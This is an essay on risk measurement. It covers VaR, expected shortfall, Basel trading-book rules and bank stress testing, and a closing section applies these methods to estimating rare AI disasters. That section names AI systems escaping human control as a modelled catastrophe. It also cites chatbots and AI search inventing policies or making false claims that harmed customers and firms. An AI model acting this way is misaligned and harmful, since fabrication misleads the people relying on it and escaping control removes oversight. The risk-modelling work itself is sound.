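He lists six ways in which risk management can fail: mismeasuring known risks, leaving risks out, not telling top managers about them, not monitoring them, not managing them, or using the wrong measure. UBS failed by these criteria, regardless of how much it lost. Its own report to shareholders says that its internal reports on housing risk were too complex, contained outdated data or did not reach the right people.

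### Goldman Sachs and ten days of small losses

In December 2006, Goldman Sachs's mortgage business lost money ten days in a row. The losses were small, but David Viniar, the chief financial officer, compared each business's daily profit or loss with what the risk models implied, and he called a meeting. According to *Risk Mismanagement* (Nocera, 2009), about 15 traders and risk managers spent three hours reviewing the bank's positions, its VaR and other models, and how the mortgage market "felt". They decided to get "closer to home", traders' term for reducing risk, and Goldman sold some of its mortgage securities and hedged others.

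A count of exceptions would have missed this warning if every loss was smaller than the VaR. If the desk normally lost money on 30% of days and the days were independent, the probability of ten losses in a row would be only about 6 in a million. The real probability was higher because prices of securities that rarely trade tend to adjust slowly, but Goldman still needed to know that prices were slowly falling.

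Aaron Brown, a former risk manager at Morgan Stanley, told Nocera that VaR was useful even when it began to miss regularly, because the misses meant that either the calculation was wrong or the market had changed. Later in the crisis, the VaR of one of Goldman's mortgage trades rose from $1 million to $6 million in a week. Press reports quoted in Salmon's *VaR* describe executives in 2007 ordering mortgage traders to cut risk by as much as half because VaR was soaring. One trader protested that it was the wrong price to close the positions at, but was overruled.

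Goldman's success was smaller than the story suggests. *Testimony by David A. Viniar to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations* reports that home-mortgage products brought in less than $500 million in 2007, about 1% of the bank's net revenues, and that their net revenues for 2007 and 2008 combined were negative. Viniar had reason to present the decision as ordinary caution, since the senators were examining Goldman's part in the crisis. Goldman is also a single case, chosen because it turned out well.

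Viniar said daily pricing was a key reason Goldman acted early. The bank valued nearly everything it held at current market prices and recorded the change each day as a profit or loss. A bank that kept its mortgage securities at their old prices would have recorded no run of losses to investigate.

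## Replacing value-at-risk with expected shortfall in bank rules

Neither VaR nor a count of exceptions measures how far losses exceed the VaR threshold. Portfolio A is the $100 million example from earlier sections, with normally distributed returns and a daily volatility of 1%. Portfolio B has the same returns, except that it loses $50 million on about one day in 1,000, picked at random from the worst 1% of days. Both have a one-day 99% VaR of $2.33 million. On days when losses exceed that amount, A loses $2.67 million on average and B loses $7.40 million.

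In 2016 the Basel Committee decided to base capital for trading losses on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. The EU, Britain and the United States have not yet put that decision into force.

### When diversification raises VaR

VaR can also make a diversified portfolio look riskier than a concentrated one. A loan that has a 0.9% chance of losing 100, and otherwise loses nothing, has a 99% VaR of zero because the chance of a loss is below 1%. Two such loans that default independently have a 1.8% chance (1 − 0.991²) of at least one default, so their combined VaR is 100.

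| Holding | 99% VaR | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One loan of 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Two independent loans of 100 | 100 | 100.8 |
| One loan of 200 | 0 | 180 |

A bank with a VaR limit of 50 could lend 200 to one borrower but could not split the money between two. Expected shortfall correctly ranks the split loans as less risky.

Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four conditions that a sensible measure of risk should meet:

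- If one portfolio loses at least as much as another in every possible outcome, its risk is at least as high.
- Doubling every position doubles the risk.
- Adding $1 million in cash lowers the risk by $1 million.
- The risk of two portfolios together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

VaR always meets the first three, but with the loans it fails the fourth, called subadditivity. A bank relies on subadditivity when it gives each trading desk its own limit. If the measure is subadditive and every desk stays within its limit, the firm's total risk cannot exceed the sum of the limits. With VaR, the firm's total can far exceed that sum even when every desk is within its limit.

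How often VaR fails to be subadditive in practice is open to dispute. It is subadditive when returns follow a joint normal distribution. *Fat Tails, VaR and Subadditivity* (Danielsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2013) showed that it is also subadditive far enough into the tail for a broad class of fat-tailed returns, as long as the average loss is finite. The failures mostly involve positions that usually lose nothing but occasionally lose a lot, such as loans and sold options, and banks held many such positions in 2007.

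Critics also object to the second condition. A position ten times as large can be more than ten times as risky, because the owner may be unable to sell it without driving down the price, as LTCM found.

### The formula and the choice of 97.5%

Expected shortfall at probability *p* is the average of all the VaRs at *p* and at smaller probabilities:

ES(*p*) = (1/*p*) × ∫₀^*p* VaR(*u*) d*u*

For the single loan, VaR(*u*) is 100 when *u* is below 0.9% and zero when *u* is between 0.9% and 1%, which gives the 90 in the table. If losses vary continuously, the formula gives the average loss on days when the loss exceeds the VaR.

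For normal returns with a mean of zero, the integral equals φ(*z*)/*p* sigmas, where φ is the height of the normal curve and *z* is the VaR threshold in sigmas. The Basel Committee set *p* at 2.5%, which makes *z* 1.96, φ(*z*) 0.0584 and expected shortfall 2.34 sigmas, almost the same as the 99% VaR of 2.33 sigmas. Portfolio A's figure therefore rises only from $2.33 million to $2.34 million, while Portfolio B's rises to $4.23 million.

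With a power-law tail of exponent α, the ratio of the new measure to the old one is

α/(α − 1) × 0.4^(1/α)

The increase is 6% if α is 4, 11% if α is 3, 26% if α is 2 and 63% if α is 1.5. An ordinary share portfolio has an α of around 3, so the new measure adds only about a tenth. It adds much more for portfolios like B, but only if the data include the large loss. For the strategy that earns 3% until it loses half, ten years of data without a loss give an expected shortfall of zero, the same as the VaR. The data period can therefore matter more than the measure, and the Basel Committee changed the data period first.

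### Stressed VaR

In July 2009 the Committee added a second capital charge to the one from 1996. Besides its usual VaR, a bank had to calculate a "stressed VaR" for its current portfolio, using data from a continuous twelve-month period of severe losses such as 2007–08. It then had to hold capital of at least three times the average of each. In its consultation paper *CP9/26*, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) calls the 2009 package a necessary short-term fix that left the rules much more fragmented. In a crisis, a bank also has to hold capital twice for the same risk, because its recent data then resemble its stress data.

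### The Fundamental Review of the Trading Book

The lasting replacement is the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), which the Committee adopted in January 2016 and revised in January 2019. A bank that uses its own model under the FRTB calculates a ten-day expected shortfall at the 97.5% confidence level, then adjusts it in several ways.

**Stress period.** The bank searches the years since 2007 for the twelve months that would have been worst for its current portfolio. Some of its holdings may not have existed then, so it uses a reduced set of prices and interest rates that go back far enough, and scales up the result:

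ES = ES(reduced set, stress period) × ES(full set, today) ÷ ES(reduced set, today)

The ratio of the last two terms cannot be less than 1. If the reduced set gives $8 million in the stress period and $2 million today, and the full set gives $2.4 million today, the result is $9.6 million. The calculation assumes the missing holdings would add the same proportion to losses in a crisis as they do now. That assumption would be badly wrong for a product like the mortgage tranches of 2006, whose prices hardly moved until they collapsed. The FRTB avoids that case by barring banks from using their own models for securitisations.

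A ten-day horizon is too short for assets that a bank cannot sell quickly. The FRTB sets horizons of 10 days for shares in large companies, 20 for shares in small ones, 60 for the credit risk of low-rated companies and up to 120 for more complex credit. If two positions have the same ten-day risk, the one with a 60-day horizon has a charge √6 (about 2.45) times as large as the one with a 10-day horizon. However, these horizons do not change when an asset becomes harder to sell. Sterling interest rates are in the 10-day group, yet in September 2022 the Bank of England had to step in to buy British government bonds.

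The new rules give banks less credit for diversification. A bank calculates expected shortfall once for its whole portfolio and once for each class of risk, such as shares or interest rates. The charge is halfway between the whole-portfolio figure and the sum of the figures for each class.

The multiplier falls from 3 to 1.5, but can be as high as 2 for a bank with many exceptions. The table compares the three sets of rules for the example portfolio, assuming normally distributed returns, a single class of risk, and volatility of 0.6% now and 3% in the worst past year. It leaves out separate charges for defaults.

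| Rule | Charge while volatility is 0.6% | Charge after volatility has settled at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1996: VaR | $13.2 million | $66.2 million |
| 2009: VaR plus stressed VaR | $79.4 million | $132.4 million |
| FRTB, 10-day horizon | $33.3 million | $33.3 million |
| FRTB, 60-day horizon | $81.5 million | $81.5 million |

If volatility jumps to 3%, the chance of losing more than the capital charge within ten days is roughly 8% under the 1996 rule and about 0.02% under the FRTB with a 10-day horizon. Nearly all of this improvement comes from calibrating the charge to a stress period. The charge also stays the same when the crisis comes, so the bank has less reason to sell in a falling market.

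### Charges for risks with too little data

Before a bank can include a risk factor, such as a price or interest rate, in its expected shortfall model, it has to show that the market trades it often enough. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the British rules require either 100 verifiable prices over the past year, or 24 with at least four in every 90-day period. If a risk factor is "non-modellable" because it fails this test, the bank removes it from the model and holds separate capital against it, based on a stress scenario.

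These charges have turned out larger than regulators expected. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the test does not distinguish well between prices that are infrequent and prices that nobody can observe. It proposes to require 16 prices instead of 24 where the horizon is already longer than 20 days. Factors with sound data but too few prices would stay in the model and also attract a smaller separate charge. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (June 2026) also attributes the size of the charges to missing prices, which data vendors have had little incentive to collect because so few banks worldwide use the new models.

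Both regulators would also let a newly issued product qualify with fewer prices, in proportion to the time it has existed. This makes sense as a test of whether a price is real, but the test counts prices regardless of how they moved, so a product can pass with prices from only one calm year.

### Larger errors when tails are fat

Critics of expected shortfall are right that its dependence on the most extreme losses makes it harder to estimate than value-at-risk (VaR), but only when tails are fat. With 250 days of past results, the 97.5% expected shortfall is roughly the average of the worst six. If returns are normal, its standard error is about 9% of the true value, compared with 10% for a 99% VaR. If returns follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the standard error is about 29% for expected shortfall and 23% for VaR. Yamai and Yoshiba of the Bank of Japan reached the same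 conclusion in 2002 and warned that expected shortfall needs a larger sample when losses are fat-tailed.

Expected shortfall is therefore least reliable for the portfolios that prompted its adoption. This is a good reason to hold a margin above the estimate, but a weaker reason to return to VaR, which is steadier for these portfolios partly because it leaves out the losses that are hard to measure.

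### Whether anyone can backtest it

A more technical objection began with a 2011 paper by the statistician Tilmann Gneiting. Forecasters can compete fairly if there is a scoring rule under which the true value earns the best average score in the long run. Statisticians call a quantity with such a rule "elicitable". VaR has one. For a forecast *v* and an actual loss *L*, the score is

*p* × *v* + max(*L* − *v*, 0)

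and the lowest average wins. Gneiting showed that no rule of this kind exists for expected shortfall alone, and some commentators concluded that nobody could backtest it.

Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely (2014) replied in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* that elicitability is needed to rank rival models, while a backtest only has to check one model against the results. Banks had never used a scoring rule to backtest VaR either. One of their tests adds up the losses on the days that exceed the 97.5% VaR, each divided by the expected shortfall forecast for that day. Over *T* days,

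*Z* = 1 − (sum of loss ÷ forecast) ÷ (*T* × *p*)

*Z* should average zero if the model is right, and it is negative if losses are too large or too frequent. Over 250 days, a value below about −0.7 is significant at the 5% level for a wide range of tail shapes. Suppose a bank forecasts an expected shortfall of $2.34 million and has six exceptions with an average loss of $5 million. *Z* is then −1.05, so the test rejects the model, although counting exceptions would not reveal a problem because the expected number is 6.25.

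Their reply refutes the claim that expected shortfall cannot be backtested. Fissler and Ziegel later weakened the original objection by proving that VaR and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair. But neither result can make up for a lack of data on rare losses. In 78% of years, portfolio B has no $50 million loss, and no test can distinguish it from portfolio A using data from those years.

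The Basel Committee avoided the problem of backtesting expected shortfall by using it to set capital while continuing to backtest VaR. A trading desk must stop using its own model if it has more than 12 exceptions to its 99% VaR in a year, or more than 30 to its 97.5% VaR. Because the test only counts exceptions, it still ignores the size of losses.

### Preparing for the last crisis

Calibrating to the worst year since 2007 prepares a bank for a repeat of that year. A bank that used 2008 as its stress year would have expected bonds to offset falling shares, but this did not happen in 2022.

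The limit on diversification credit partly protects against the failure of a hedge between shares and bonds. Suppose that in the 2008 stress data the bank's shares have an expected shortfall of $10 million, its bonds $6 million and the two together $7 million. The charge, before the multiplier, is halfway between the combined figure of $7 million and the separate figures' sum of $16 million, or $11.5 million. That is less than the bank could lose if the hedge failed completely, but much more than the combined shortfall in the 2008 data. For shocks with no precedent since 2007, regulators have to rely on invented scenarios.

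### Where the rules stand in December 2026

Canada and Japan have implemented the FRTB. The EU has postponed it twice and plans to start on 1 January 2027, with concessions that last until the end of 2029. The main concession is an optional multiplier for any bank whose capital requirement would otherwise rise. If the old rules require €100 million and the new ones €130 million, the bank multiplies the new figure by 0.77. It recalculates the multiplier every three months, so the old rules will in effect still determine its total requirement.

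The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* gives competition with foreign banks as the reason for the adjustments. The European Parliament and the Council had three months from June to object to them, or six if they extended the period. The Commission is also working on permanent changes. Wilkes (2026) reported on 3 December, in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, that the permanent changes would probably drop a discount for banks on the standardised approach, which uses regulators' formulas instead of a bank's own model.

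On 19 March 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall and adding longer horizons for less liquid risks (Federal Reserve, *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework*, 2026). The rules would cover the largest banks and any others whose trading activity exceeds $5 billion or is at least 10% of their assets. The Federal Reserve (2026) estimates in a memo that the full Basel package, most of which does not concern trading, would raise the largest banks' core capital requirements by 1.4%. A separate cut in the surcharge for the most important banks would turn that increase into a 2.4% decrease. The Federal Reserve's board approved the proposals by six votes to one, with Governor Michael Barr dissenting, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Gayed (2026), in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, reports that the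 board will vote on the final rules on 10 December.

Britain will introduce the standardised approach on 1 January 2027 and the new internal models a year later. Until then, banks can keep using their existing models. The Prudential Regulation Authority says that "a surprisingly small number of firms" had been planning to adopt the new models, and Bautzer (2026) reports in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* that the EU's concessions have done little to encourage their use there. The standardised approach typically requires more capital, but banks that use it avoid the price counts and the desk-by-desk tests. If most banks choose it, regulators rather than banks will estimate how bad the worst 2.5% of cases could be, through the risk weights they set for everyone.

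## Stress testing: choosing scenarios

A stress test is a calculation of what a bank would lose in a chosen event, such as a deep recession, and how much capital it would have left. The event need not appear in any data window, and nobody has to estimate its probability. The result depends heavily on the choice of event, and before 2008 banks mostly chose mild ones.

### From a scenario to a capital ratio

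Suppose a bank tests itself against a recession in which unemployment reaches 10%, house prices fall by 30% and share prices halve. Its staff translate the scenario into a loss rate for each type of asset, usually with models fitted to earlier recessions. Data from those recessions therefore affect the result even when the scenario has no precedent.

| Asset | Amount | Amount counted in the capital ratio | Loss rate | Loss |
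|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $40 billion | $20 billion | 3% | $1.2 billion |
| Business loans | $30 billion | $30 billion | 6% | $1.8 billion |
| Shares and bonds for trading | $10 billion | $10 billion | 15% | $1.5 billion |
| Cash and Treasury bills | $20 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | $100 billion | $60 billion | | $4.5 billion |

The bank starts with $6.6 billion of capital. Capital rules count safer assets at less than their full value, which puts the bank's counted assets at $60 billion and its capital ratio at 11%. Over the two years of the scenario, it loses $4.5 billion and earns $1.8 billion from its ordinary business. That leaves $3.9 billion of capital and a ratio of 6.5% (if the counted assets stay at $60 billion), which is above the 4.5% minimum.

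Other banks would be in the same recession, and their forced sales could lower the prices of the securities this bank holds. Lenders might also charge it more. If these second-round effects take another 10% off its trading assets and add $0.5 billion to its borrowing costs, the ratio drops to 4.0% and the bank fails the test.

The bank then has to act on the result. It could raise $0.3 billion of new capital, or it could halve its trading assets in advance, which would leave a ratio of 6.6% if its income did not change. Firms can easily skip this step. Lehman Brothers failed even though it had estimates of how falling house prices would affect subprime loans.

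In its June stress test of large American banks, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected total losses of more than $708 billion but a fall of only 1.6 percentage points in the banks' combined capital ratio. The scenario, published in February for 32 banks, included a rise in unemployment to 10%. Governor Michael Barr equates one percentage point with about $115 billion in recent tests (Barr, 2025). On that basis, the losses alone would have lowered the ratio by about six points, but projected income offset most of them. An optimistic income forecast can therefore distort the result as much as an optimistic loss forecast.

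### Historical, hypothetical and reverse tests

In a historical test, the bank applies the price changes of a past crisis to its present holdings. The stress period in the new capital rules works in a similar way. Managers cannot dismiss such a scenario as impossible, and its price changes are consistent with one another because they happened at the same time. But a test based on August 1998 would have shown no danger in the share-trading strategies that failed in August 2007.

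In a hypothetical test, the designer invents the event. Before 2022, for example, a bank could have tested a large fall in shares and government bonds together, which the previous two decades of data did not contain. The designer has to make the invented movements consistent with each other, and managers can more easily call the scenario far-fetched.

A reverse test starts from failure and works back to what could cause it. The bank in the table falls below the minimum once its capital drops under $2.7 billion. With $1.8 billion of income, and leaving out second-round effects, it can absorb $5.7 billion of losses. If its other losses are as in the table, it reaches that limit when business loans lose 10% instead of 6%, or when mortgages lose 6% instead of 3%. The staff then look for events that could produce those losses. Like Taleb's advice to limit exposure, a reverse test doesn't require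 estimating probabilities. It can still miss a danger that the model leaves out, such as depositors withdrawing their money.

### Why banks ran mild tests before 2008

Haldane partly blamed short memory. People think a danger is less likely the longer ago it last occurred, and eventually treat its probability as zero. The crises of 1987, 1998 and 2007 came roughly ten years apart, and he suggested that ten years might be the limit of risk managers' memory.

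Banks also left out the effects of trouble at other firms. When Haldane recalculated the VaR of major British banks assuming that other banks were also under stress, the median rose by about 40% and some estimates almost doubled. A single bank could not have made this calculation well for the whole system, because it did not know what its trading partners owed to everyone else.

His account of the banks' incentives comes from a seminar that the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority held with bankers a few years before the crisis. Officials asked which stresses the banks routinely tested, found them very modest and asked why. One banker replied that nobody had any incentive to run a severe test and show it to management, because if such a shock came, the staff would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway.

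This is one official's recollection, told after governments had rescued the banks. But the banker's reasoning is sound, because someone who presents a severe test has to argue with the traders now, while much of the benefit goes to creditors and taxpayers. That reasoning also fits the behaviour of the UBS staff who discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic.

When British officials later asked banks to test a scenario like the crisis then under way, some said it would take months, because they ran such tests only once a year for their regulators. Haldane called this "regulatory camouflage". He wanted the authorities to set common scenarios, use the banks' responses to calculate a second round of losses, and have each bank's results published.

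### The American test of 2009

In February 2009, shortly after Haldane's speech, American regulators began testing the country's 19 largest banks against common scenarios. Bernanke (2009) said in *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* that these banks held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. In the harsher scenario, according to Retail Banker International, the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009, unemployment was 8.9% and house prices fell by 22%, with limited recovery in 2010.

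The regulators published the results on 7 May. A *Wall Street Journal* headline listed by beSpacific put the projected losses at up to $599 billion, and ten banks had to raise a total of $75 billion. Nearly all the banks had enough capital by a broad measure, according to the official overview quoted in *Bank Stress Test Results Released* (2009), but the ten had too little common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Nine raised the money without more government funds, and the Treasury put more into the tenth, the car-loan company GMAC.

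*Statement on Stress Test Proposal* (Barr, 2025) credits the test with restoring confidence and helping banks raise capital. *Statement from Treasury Secretary Tim Geithner Regarding the Treasury Capital Assistance Program* (Geithner, 2009) emphasised that publication let investors judge the banks for themselves. A study of share prices by Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino supports part of this explanation. Investors had largely worked out which banks would need capital, but they had not known how large the shortfalls would be.

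The Treasury had also promised to supply any capital that private investors would not, so regulators could publish bad results without causing a run. Bank shares began to recover in early March, two months before the results came out, which suggests that this promise and the other rescue measures mattered at least as much as the published figures. The severity of the scenario is a weaker explanation for the recovery. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, higher than in the harsher scenario, although house prices fell much less than that scenario assumed.

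### Banks that passed and then failed

The United States had already tied capital to a stress test once. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large government-sponsored mortgage companies, had to hold enough capital to survive a scenario set by their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO). *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) examined how OFHEO's model treated 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. OFHEO never changed the model or re-estimated its parameters while the rule was in force, so the model could not reflect the change in lending before 2007. The paper also found that the scenario's fall in house prices was too mild.

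According to Barr, OFHEO had spent more than five years taking the model through public consultation. *Central Bank Stress Tests* (Dowd, 2015) adds that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could increase the risks that the model did not capture. In 2002 a team commissioned by Fannie Mae and led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz put the probability of either company failing at essentially zero, but the government took control of both in 2008.

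The European stress test of July 2011 measured whether banks had enough capital, but not whether they could survive if lenders refused to renew their loans. Dexia, a French-Belgian bank that lent to local governments, had a capital ratio of 10.4% after the adverse scenario, more than twice the 5% pass mark. By October it needed a rescue. It had financed long-term loans with short-term borrowing, and lenders withdrew as they became worried about its holdings of Greek and other southern European bonds. It also had to provide more collateral on interest-rate swaps.

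Silicon Valley Bank had both a funding problem and large losses on safe bonds. At the end of 2022 it held about $91 billion of bonds it intended to hold to maturity, so accounting rules let it value them at cost. Because interest rates had risen sharply, the bonds' market value was about $15 billion lower, a gap nearly as large as the bank's $16 billion of equity. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion. By the next day, when regulators closed the bank, they had asked for another $100 billion.

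The Federal Reserve had not yet included Silicon Valley Bank in its stress test, because the bank had grown quickly and the rules gave it until 2024. Including it would probably not have exposed the danger, because the main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 were deep recessions with low or falling interest rates, which raise the value of bonds. A bond portfolio that loses 6% for each percentage-point rise in rates would have gained value in the test but lost heavily when rates rose. The bank's own calculations showed a problem with rising rates, but its managers responded by assuming that depositors would stay longer, which reduced the measured risk.

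### Whether one official model makes banks safer

Kevin Dowd thinks official stress tests make the banking system more dangerous because banks that must all satisfy the same regulator's model will adopt similar models and miss the same risks. They will also tend to sell the same assets in a crisis, when a more varied group of banks would include some buyers. This could happen even if the official model worked well for each bank on its own.

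Dowd also objects that the tests use too few scenarios and set low pass marks. In the 2014 British test, the average capital ratio fell from 10% to 7.3%, against a pass mark of 4.5%. He argues that a central bank could never announce that the banking system was weak, because the announcement would destroy the confidence the central bank is supposed to protect. The 2009 test is a partial counterexample, since regulators told more than half the banks to raise capital, but they had Treasury money to support the banks.

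In a September 2025 speech reported by GARP, an association of risk managers, Barr said the stress test had directly contributed to a rise in large banks' common equity ratios, from 5% after the financial crisis to 12% or more. The extra capital can absorb losses from events that no scenario included, so a flawed test can still make a bank safer. But regulators could also require more capital without a test, so the increase does not show that Dowd's objection to a common model is wrong.

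Barr also suggests varying the test. FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes* reports that, in the same speech, he described additional scenarios such as high inflation during a recession and the failure of large firms outside banking. Like Dowd, he fears what he calls a "model monoculture", and he thinks publishing the Federal Reserve's models in full would make one more likely.

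### The Federal Reserve's changes of September 2026

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve Board voted 6–1 to adopt the changes that Barr had opposed (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Board will invite public comment every year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models, and will average each bank's results over two years.

The averaging starts in 2028 so that it uses only models the public has been able to comment on, according to *Fed, bankaların stres testine yönelik değişiklikleri tamamladı*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. Banks with large trading operations will face two sudden market shocks each year, and the one that causes a bank the larger loss will count towards its result. The Board expects the package to halve the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements without changing their total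 much.

The averaged figure sets a bank's stress capital buffer, which it must hold above the minimum. The buffer depends mainly on how far the bank's ratio falls in the test. For the bank in the table, the ratio falls 4.5 points before second-round effects. If it falls 6.5 points in the next year's test, the average is 5.5, and the buffer reflects the full increase only after another year. If results in different years were independent, averaging alone would halve the typical yearly change. Averaging makes planning easier for banks but delays the response when a bank's risk has really risen.

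Banking groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024 to get more say over the scenarios. American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* explains that the Board had announced its plans just before the lawsuit, citing changes in administrative law. In a statement of support, a Board member argued that openness would increase confidence in the test's fairness and that public comments would improve the models (Federal Reserve, 2025). These are good reasons when the result determines how much capital a bank must hold. Outsiders could also have found a fault like the one in OFHEO's house-price scenario.

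Barr, the only member to vote against the changes, had warned that banks would object to whatever raised their requirements and say nothing about risks the models underestimated. They could also buy assets that the published models treated too leniently, or use hedges that looked good on the test date but would be hard to maintain in a crisis. Supervisors quoted by GARP reply that examiners can watch for changes in a bank's portfolio and make it hold enough capital. Examiners would notice an obvious change at one bank more easily than a gradual move by many banks into the same assets.

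Barr also questions the promise that total requirements will hardly change. He calculated that the proposed models for loan, trading and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 tests. The Board expected a new model of banks' income to offset most of this. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the income model would use figures from the banks, which would have a reason to make them optimistic. His figures concern the 2025 proposals, but 鲍's report on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, describes the final rules as largely the same.

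The delay that worries Barr has already begun. In February 2026 the Board kept banks' existing buffers instead of updating them with that year's results. Barr dissented and, in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), called those buffers outdated.

In April 2025 he had suggested that the Federal Reserve could remove the test from its binding capital rules and raise ordinary capital requirements to compensate. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, also wants supervisors to use the test to find weaknesses rather than to set capital. Banks would then gain less from gaming the test, and supervisors could change a scenario as soon as a new danger appeared. Supervisors would still need the power to make a bank act on a bad result.

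## Estimating rare AI disasters from a record with few large harms

A bank supervisor can base a severe scenario on the 2008 crisis, but there is no comparable year for artificial intelligence. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) examined ways to estimate the chance of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological attacks, and of AI systems escaping human control. They point out that these catastrophes have not occurred, so nobody can check an estimate against them. The available record is a few years of smaller incidents, and by one measure the trend is favorable.

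### Four times the incidents from twenty times the use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that works on insurance for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The company built an index of incidents from public databases, lawsuits and developers' disclosures, and an index of usage from message counts, business spending and the volume of text processed. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350% a year.

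Usage grew by 350% a year, which multiplied it by 4.5 each year and by about 20 over two years (4.5 × 4.5). Incidents doubled each year, so they quadrupled over the same period, but incidents per use fell by about 80%.

Neither figure measures the largest loss. If the chance of a disaster per use stayed the same, the expected number of disasters a year rose 20-fold. If that chance also fell by 80%, the expected number still quadrupled. The chance would have had to fall by 95% to keep the expected number level.

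Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions, and that the indices mix very different things. They also think the worst harms are growing. Their example from 2022 is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, which the airline had to honour. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements from Google's AI search feature had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since filed wrongful-death suits that could each settle for millions.

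These cases are illustrations, not a record of each year's largest loss. The worst loss is also likely to grow somewhat whenever there are more incidents. If losses follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5, four times as many incidents make the typical largest loss 2.5 times as big, even when no single incident has become more dangerous. But a rise from a refund to tens of millions is far too large to be explained by more incidents alone, and it fits the simpler account that people now trust AI with more important tasks.

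### Why a count of incidents is hard to interpret

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, separate three influences on any count:

reported incidents = usage × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose reported AI incidents per use fell by 80%. If the share of incidents that anyone reports also fell, from 10% to 4%, the true rate of harm fell by only 50%. If that share instead rose from 10% to 20% because journalists became more interested in AI, the true rate fell by 90%.

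For most kinds of harm, nobody knows what share of incidents is recorded. Self-driving cars are an exception, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions and miles driven. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection based mainly on news stories. The database had 75 incidents involving such vehicles from July 2014 to February 2025, with none in 57% of the months. Incidents were recorded after an average delay of 170 days, so the most recent months will usually look quieter than they were.

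Nobody counts how often people use tools for making deepfakes (realistic fake images, voices or video), so the study of deepfake fraud estimated usage from how many programmers had bookmarked eight popular deepfake projects on GitHub.

Abraham and colleagues tried several statistical models on both kinds of incident and found them inadequate on their own. They propose that expert panels, aided by the models, sort each kind of harm into one of six phases, as health agencies do with epidemics. The first phase, "No Evidenced Occurrence", covers harms with no recorded incident, which they say should not be taken as evidence that the harm is absent. Demand for such judgements is high. When the AI Incident Database wrote in a blog post that deepfake fraud was now "a default business model", the *Guardian* reported the claim four days later as the finding of a study.

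A plain count of incidents also gives a wrong refund the same weight as a death. Banks do not have this problem because they record every trading loss in money each day.

### How far a quiet record should reassure

The best argument for reassurance is that people query language models billions of times a day, and if even a tiny fraction of queries led to catastrophe, it would probably have happened by now. Scores on published tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness have also improved from one generation of models to the next. Developers learn quickly too. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of development, release and learning takes about 8 months for AI agents, compared with 10 years for cars and 50 for nuclear plants. A correction to a model can reach all its users at once. Estimates can also be useful without past disasters, since Trout and colleagues report that insurers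 priced nuclear accidents remarkably accurately in the 1970s with very little data.

This is a good argument about the risk of a single use. If there are a billion uses a day and a year passes without a disaster, the rule of three puts the chance of a disaster per use below about one in 120 billion, at 95% confidence. But with another 365 billion uses the next year, the same bound allows an average of up to three disasters. If usage grows by 350% a year, three years without a disaster allow an average of nearly 11 in the fourth. These averages are upper bounds, far above any sensible forecast, and lowering them requires evidence from outside the record.

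The bound also assumes that every use is an independent trial of the same system. But uses of one model share its flaws, so the number of separately trained models may be a better count of trials than the number of uses. Thirty models without a disaster would give an upper bound of about 10% on the chance that the next model causes a disaster.

The next AI model will also differ from those in the incident record. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. Old incidents therefore come from systems that could do much less. An analyst can either keep those incidents or discard them and have almost no data left. A bank faces the same choice when it picks a data window, but AI systems change faster and have a shorter history.

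Shared suppliers make the record even harder to interpret. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments, and warn that a defect at one of them could hit thousands of insured firms at once. This concentration can look safe for a long time. Suppose an insurer covers 900 firms, each with a 0.1% chance a year of losing $10 million to a flaw in its AI. Each firm's flaw could be separate, or three providers could each supply 300 firms, so that a flaw at one provider hits all its customers.

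| | Separate flaws | Flaws shared through three providers |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $9 million | $9 million |
| Loss from one flaw | $10 million | $3 billion |
| Chance of ten years without any loss | 0.01% | 97% |

Frequent small losses and rare large ones can have the same average, but a decade without losses is almost impossible in the first case and almost certain in the second. An insurer that sees ten years without losses should therefore suspect that its risks are either very small or concentrated in rare, large events.

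### From test queries to the worst query in use

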